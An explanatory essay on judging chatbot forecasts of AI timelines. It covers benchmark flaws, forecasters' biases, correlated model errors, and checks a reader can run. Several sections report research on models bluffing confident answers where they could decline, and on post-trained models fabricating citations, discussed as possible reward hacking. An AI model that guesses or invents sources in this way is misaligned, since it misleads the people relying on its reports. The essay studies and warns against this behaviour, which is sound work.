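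Nardo (2026) offers some support for the second explanation in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, arguing that people with good records on AI mainly earned them by taking steadily rising graphs seriously. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, expecting, for example, that the internet would split along ideological lines. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, had China centralising its AI companies by mid-2026, which didn't happen. However, Kokotajlo is well known partly because his technical predictions came true, and others who trusted a rising graph in some other field have been forgotten.

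Both methods start from history, so they are less different than Alexander's contrast suggests. Continuing a trend just uses the rate of change instead of the current level. A forecaster who asks how often AI has won olympiad gold finds a base rate of zero, but would get a very different answer by asking how fast AI's maths scores have been rising. So superforecasters may need a better choice of which history to start from more than they need a new method for AI. Todd's account of his own errors fits this, since he improved by changing which trend he followed.

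Which explanation is right matters to anyone using an AI forecaster. If forecasters had one large stroke of bad luck, a system that has predicted AI advances too late needs no special correction. Moving all its dates earlier could make them too early just as progress returns to normal. A good year on AI questions would be equally weak evidence of a system's accuracy, because it could also result from a single piece of luck.

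If the forecasting method caused these errors, they will continue, and AI forecasters are likely to share them. Developers choose and tune these systems on general questions, where expecting little change is usually accurate. A system that matches superforecasters on elections and share prices could therefore also predict AI advances too late, as they did. Asking it to assume fast progress would not obviously fix this, because that changes the assumption without adding evidence. Developers would do better to score forecasts on AI questions separately and compare them with those from a simple trend line.

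### Benchmarks as forecast targets

Some forecasts of AI progress fail because the benchmark is flawed. In Epoch AI's review, people forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the outcome was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions explained it, because it estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

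That is about 82 problems. A system that failed only those would score 83.6%, so a forecast of 88% may have been too high even for a nearly perfect programmer. The faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so models can sometimes pass those tests. Still, the forecasters may have judged AI progress better than their score on this question suggests.

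Benchmarks also change between the forecast and the outcome. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32%. The 94% score that exceeded it came after the update, so the corrections may explain part of the difference.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the time horizons of seven AI systems on the old and new versions of METR's test. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would therefore become about 5.8 months on the new one, without any change in the AI systems themselves. This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months. A forecaster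 who combined old and new results into one trend could mistake some of this difference for faster progress.

Test conditions also matter. In April 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. This 7.9-point difference is larger than the gain that five of Wu and colleagues' six models predicted for the next six months. A forecast that doesn't specify whether the system may use tools could therefore be off by more than six months of expected progress for that reason alone.

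Much of the evidence also comes from METR's time horizons, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record Costa assembled. Costa selected these results for his own analysis, so the share in the whole literature could be different. If METR's tasks favour some kind of ability, most forecasts that rely on such a record will share the same error, and checking whether they agree won't reveal it.

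A benchmark may stop being useful before a forecast several years ahead can be checked. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and further progress no longer shows. An AI system asked about 2030 can predict a score on today's tests, which will probably be near the maximum by then, or on a test nobody has written yet. The 2022 tournament avoided this problem in one question, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Changes in benchmarks can't affect that question, but its answer depends on one person's judgement. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will affirm it, and experts gave 9%.

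## Why is a fluent timeline taken for knowledge, and how can it be tested?

A chatbot's timeline is easy to believe because it gives a definite year with sensible reasons, and readers tend to treat a detailed explanation as a sign of accuracy. Developers' tests encourage models to answer this way even when they are guessing. Asking several chatbots helps less than it seems to, because they learned from much the same text. A reader can expose many bad forecasts with a few simple checks, though a forecast that passes them may still be wrong.

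### Why models give a date instead of "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They also note that bluffs are often specific. A student who doesn't know a date may write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", because only an exact date can earn the point. For an AI timeline, the equivalent is "2034" instead of "probably in the 2030s, possibly much later".

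*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who chose on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini despite its guessing.

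Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining to answer scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). For a penalty of 3, that is 75%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. A reader can add a rule like this to a question, but shouldn't assume that the answers a model still gives are reliable.

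All this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it applies to timelines only if the habit of guessing carries over. It is also hard to prove that rewards cause the guessing. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* by measuring how often twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, invented references on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

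That pattern fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the pressure to invent a source is strongest, and it didn't. Post-trained models may instead be better at following the instruction to cite something. On whether rewards are the cause, he concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would take an experiment that changes the rewards during training. Whatever the cause, asking a bare model for sources is a poor way to check its timeline unless the reader opens them.

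### Why readers believe it

People are more inclined to accept statements that are easy to take in, which psychologists call the fluency effect. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People were more likely to judge the easily readable statements true. A chatbot's tidy paragraphs are easy to read because of how they are written rather than their colour, so the experiment only suggests that they might have a similar effect.

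Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested people's trust in chatbot answers. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal probability that its answer was right, which the participants couldn't see.

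In the first experiment, with ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC of the model's internal probability | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may account for some of this overestimate. The researchers wanted a fairly even spread of model confidence, which probably made the set harder than usual, and the two models got only about half of it right. The participants had no way to know this. But a harder set can't explain why participants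 were so bad at spotting the wrong answers.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them judge which were correct. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

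Readers rated answers that began "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

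The models in this study are old, and people could look up the answers to its questions. Timelines may be harder to judge, because a reader who trusts a bad one won't find out for years. Matching the wording to the model's internal probability might not help much, since a model can be confident about a forecast for no good reason. The three reasons that usually accompany a date are weak evidence that it is right, because models can write detailed and plausible accounts of how an advance will happen that don't match what scientists later do.

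### Sixteen answers to the same question

Shared training text also makes a chatbot's timeline look better supported than it is. *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 leading models how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by late 2030. AGI means AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of tasks about as well as people. The prompt included examples of achievements that would count, such as running a multinational company for a year with record profits, along with a starting probability of 1% and a request for a mathematical or statistical model.

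The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, and the study gives the median as 12.5%. Nine of the models' answers were presented as updates of the 1% by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by a factor for the strength of the evidence. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so reaching 3% takes a factor of about 3, and reaching 47.6% takes a factor of about 90. The factors used by these nine models therefore differed about thirtyfold. The formula made the forecasts look rigorous, but each result depended almost entirely on the factor the model had chosen.

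The models then graded one another's forecasts from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including a clear rationale, rich context and a sufficiently complex statistical model. The average grade was 4.2. None of the criteria measured accuracy, since nobody knew the outcome. In the study's tables, the model with the highest forecast, pplx-70b-online, received the best grades overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the worst, although its forecast of 12.5% was closest to the median. Such grades measure how well a forecast is presented. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a related tendency of models used as judges to favour longer answers even when they contain errors.

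### A match with experts may be an echo

Davide and colleagues note that the models' median is close to the result of a survey of AI researchers, who gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. But the models' median is for 2030. The survey put the 50% point at 2047, so if the probability rises in a straight line between 2027 and 2047, the researchers' figure for 2030 would be about 16%. Davide and colleagues also concede that the models and the researchers didn't get the same question. Only three of the 16 individual models came within three percentage points of 10%, so a user who asked just one model would probably have got a figure further than that from the survey's.

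Even an exact match with the survey would be weak evidence that the models can forecast. Surveys of AI researchers and press coverage of them had been online for years before these models' training ended, and seven of the 16 answers referred to published predictions, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. A model can repeat what experts usually predict without any insight into AI, and the experts may be wrong. To show that it adds something, the model would have to differ from the survey and turn out to be more accurate.

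Web search can create echoes too, as when ChatGPT quoted its own October forecast of the singularity in support of its December one.

### Why several models are not several witnesses

If three chatbots all answer "around 2030", their agreement may be weaker evidence than three independent forecasts, depending on how correlated their errors are. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. For 16 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 1.9, and adding more models at the same correlation would never raise it above 2.

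Nobody has measured this correlation for long AI timelines, but there are signs that it is high. Each of the six models in the study by Wu and colleagues gave dates that were too late on average. When three coding models from different companies agreed about whether an attempt at a task would succeed, they were usually wrong. These models were trained on overlapping text and had similar post-training, so they are likely to share mistakes.

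Disagreement between models can be more useful to a reader than agreement. If one chatbot gives an event a 3% chance and another gives it 48%, and both have roughly the same information, at least one has used it badly. A reader who asked only one chatbot would miss this.

Asking one model to take different points of view doesn't produce independent opinions either. Scott Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute what would happen if a user told a forecasting system to adopt the views of people who expect fast AI progress. According to his account on Astral Codex Ten, they replied that this doesn't work, because the system just gives higher estimates for all AI-related questions without working out the implications. Someone who expected fast progress would raise some estimates and lower others, such as the probability that today's best model will still be the best in a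 year.

This is an expert impression without published figures, so it may not hold for every system. One can instead ask a conditional question, such as whether a policy would help if AI far surpassed people by 2030. But when the institute tested conditional questions around 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

### Check the starting point, then ask again

Before asking for a timeline, a reader can ask the chatbot for today's date and the newest AI models it has information about, with their release dates, and then check the list against recent news. If the list is a year old, the forecast probably starts from systems that newer ones have far surpassed, and the reader can turn on web search or paste in recent results. The reader can also ask which current result the forecast starts from and what rate of improvement it assumes, because a chatbot may list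 the newest models correctly and then give a date that doesn't depend on them.

The next check is to repeat the question, each time in a new conversation so that the chatbot can't copy its earlier answer. Invented facts often change between attempts. In a study by Kalai and colleagues, four models each answered every question twice, judged whether their two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced errors for all four models but also removed some correct answers.

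A reader can also test the chatbot by rewording the question. "When will AI be able to do a month of a programmer's work?" and "How likely is it that AI can do this by the end of 2028?" are about the same event. If the chatbot answers "2027" to one and "20%" to the other, it has no settled forecast. Both versions should have the same task and success rate, since changing either can justify a different answer.

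If a chatbot answers the same question five times with dates from 2027 to 2036, the spread is a better guide to its uncertainty than any single answer. A narrow spread is less informative, because a chatbot that has learned one popular prediction may repeat it every time.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Some sets of probabilities can't all be right, whatever happens. Suppose a chatbot gives a 30% chance that AI will do a month of programming by 2028 and, in a new conversation, a 55% chance that it won't. (These numbers are invented.) One of the two must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 85%.

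Other checks work in the same way:

| Check | Invented answers | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | By 2028: 30%. Not by 2028: 55% | The total is 85%, not 100% |
| Separate periods | By the end of 2028: 30%. From 2029 to 2031: 35%. Later or never: 50% | The total is 115%, not 100% |
| Later deadline | By the end of 2028: 30%. By the end of 2030: 25% | Anything that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030 |
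| Harder version | At 50% success: 30%. At 80% success: 40% | A system that succeeds 80% of the time also meets the 50% standard |

The check exposes a contradiction without showing which answer is wrong. In the 85% example, the chance of success by 2028 is 30% according to the first answer and 45% according to the second. A simple repair is to split the missing 15 points equally between the two answers, which gives 37.5% and 62.5%. This slightly reduces the total squared error on the two questions, from 0.793 to 0.781 if AI reaches the milestone by 2028 and from 0.293 to 0.281 if it doesn't.

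However, the reader may care about only one of the questions, and making the answers consistent can worsen that forecast. On "by 2028" alone, the repair lowers the squared error from 0.49 to 0.39 if the milestone arrives by then, but raises it from 0.09 to 0.14 if it doesn't.

Passing these checks shows that a chatbot's forecasts are coherent, but not that they are accurate. A chatbot passes the opposites check if it gives 1% to a question and 99% to its opposite, or the reverse. A program that gave 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite would also pass every time, without using any information about AI.

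Whether enforcing consistency improves real forecasts depends on how it is done. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several methods on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. A system built on GPT-5.1, with search, forecast each question along with related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a different threshold. The researchers then tried to reconcile the answers:

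| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to reconcile forecasts, using their reasoning | −9.3% | 82–90% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| An untrained model told to reconcile them | +4.0% | All |

The two methods that removed every contradiction either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. The trained model did best because it could use the reasons behind each forecast. Without them, its improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as adjusting the numbers mechanically. If two forecasts conflict because one search found an important article that the other missed, it makes sense to move towards the better-informed forecast rather than settle halfway between them.

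Most readers can't train a model, but they can compare the reasons behind two conflicting answers and look for a fact that appears in only one. They can also average repeated forecasts, which gave most of the benefit in this study. It isn't known whether either would help as much with AI timelines, because the test questions covered general events and resolved within a few months.

### Compare the date with a trend line

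A reader can also compare the chatbot's date with a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Single benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because models soon reach the maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale.

They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to all the scores at once let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units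 a year.

The scale can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues estimated that a model's 50% horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58). A month of work, or 167 hours, corresponds to a capability of about 3.74, which is 1.09 units above GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the date when models reach it depends on which rate of progress the forecaster uses:

| Rate of progress | Units a year | Month-long horizon |
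|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | September 2028 |
| Main estimate | 0.55 | August 2027 |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | March 2027 |

These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The low end is less than a month, so even three years of continued progress might not be enough for a month-long task. A simpler calculation gives a similar date. If horizons double every four months, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, they reach 167 hours in May 2027. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the conversion formula was fitted to METR's time horizons.

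Trend lines also miss changes in the trend. Ho and colleagues found that an extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Developers had just begun to release reasoning models, and every model that advanced the frontier in that period was a reasoning model. The researchers deliberately chose an unfavorable starting date, so the error is close to the worst case for that period. A larger change could cause a larger error, and a slowdown in spending on computing power could make the trend line overestimate progress.

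If a chatbot answers "2029" to the question about a month of programming, its date is later than any in the table. That date could still be right, because real jobs are messier than METR's tasks and users may need a success rate well above 50%. The reader can ask the chatbot what date the current trend implies and why its own date differs. A useful reply includes a specific cause and an estimate of the delay it adds, such as two years to go from 50% to 95% success. If the reply only mentions "remaining challenges", the reader has little reason to prefer the chatbot's date to the trend line.

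### Ask for a scored record

The most direct evidence is a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. The chatbot is a bad source for this, since it may invent a record as readily as a citation. Readers can look for one published by someone else and check that it covers the same model with the same tools, that the questions were still open when the model answered, and that some of them concerned AI capabilities. A good record for a forecasting system doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that uses the same model.

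If no such record exists, a reader can start one by asking the chatbot for probabilities on AI questions that will be settled within a few months, such as whether any model will reach a given benchmark score by a given date. The reader writes down the answers and calculates the Brier score once the outcomes are known. To be worth using, the chatbot should score below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and preferably also beat forecasts made by extending a trend line.

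Ten questions are too few to test a chatbot's forecasts. A perfectly calibrated chatbot that gives 80% to ten different events will still score worse than 0.25 about 12% of the time, through bad luck. A chatbot that gives 80% to ten events that are actually coin flips will beat 0.25 about 17% of the time. With 100 questions, either result would happen less than once in 500 trials.

That calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but one strong new model could settle 20 of the 100 questions at once. Spreading the questions over different abilities and several months reduces this problem. But at ten questions a month, reaching 100 would take most of a year, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model being tested.
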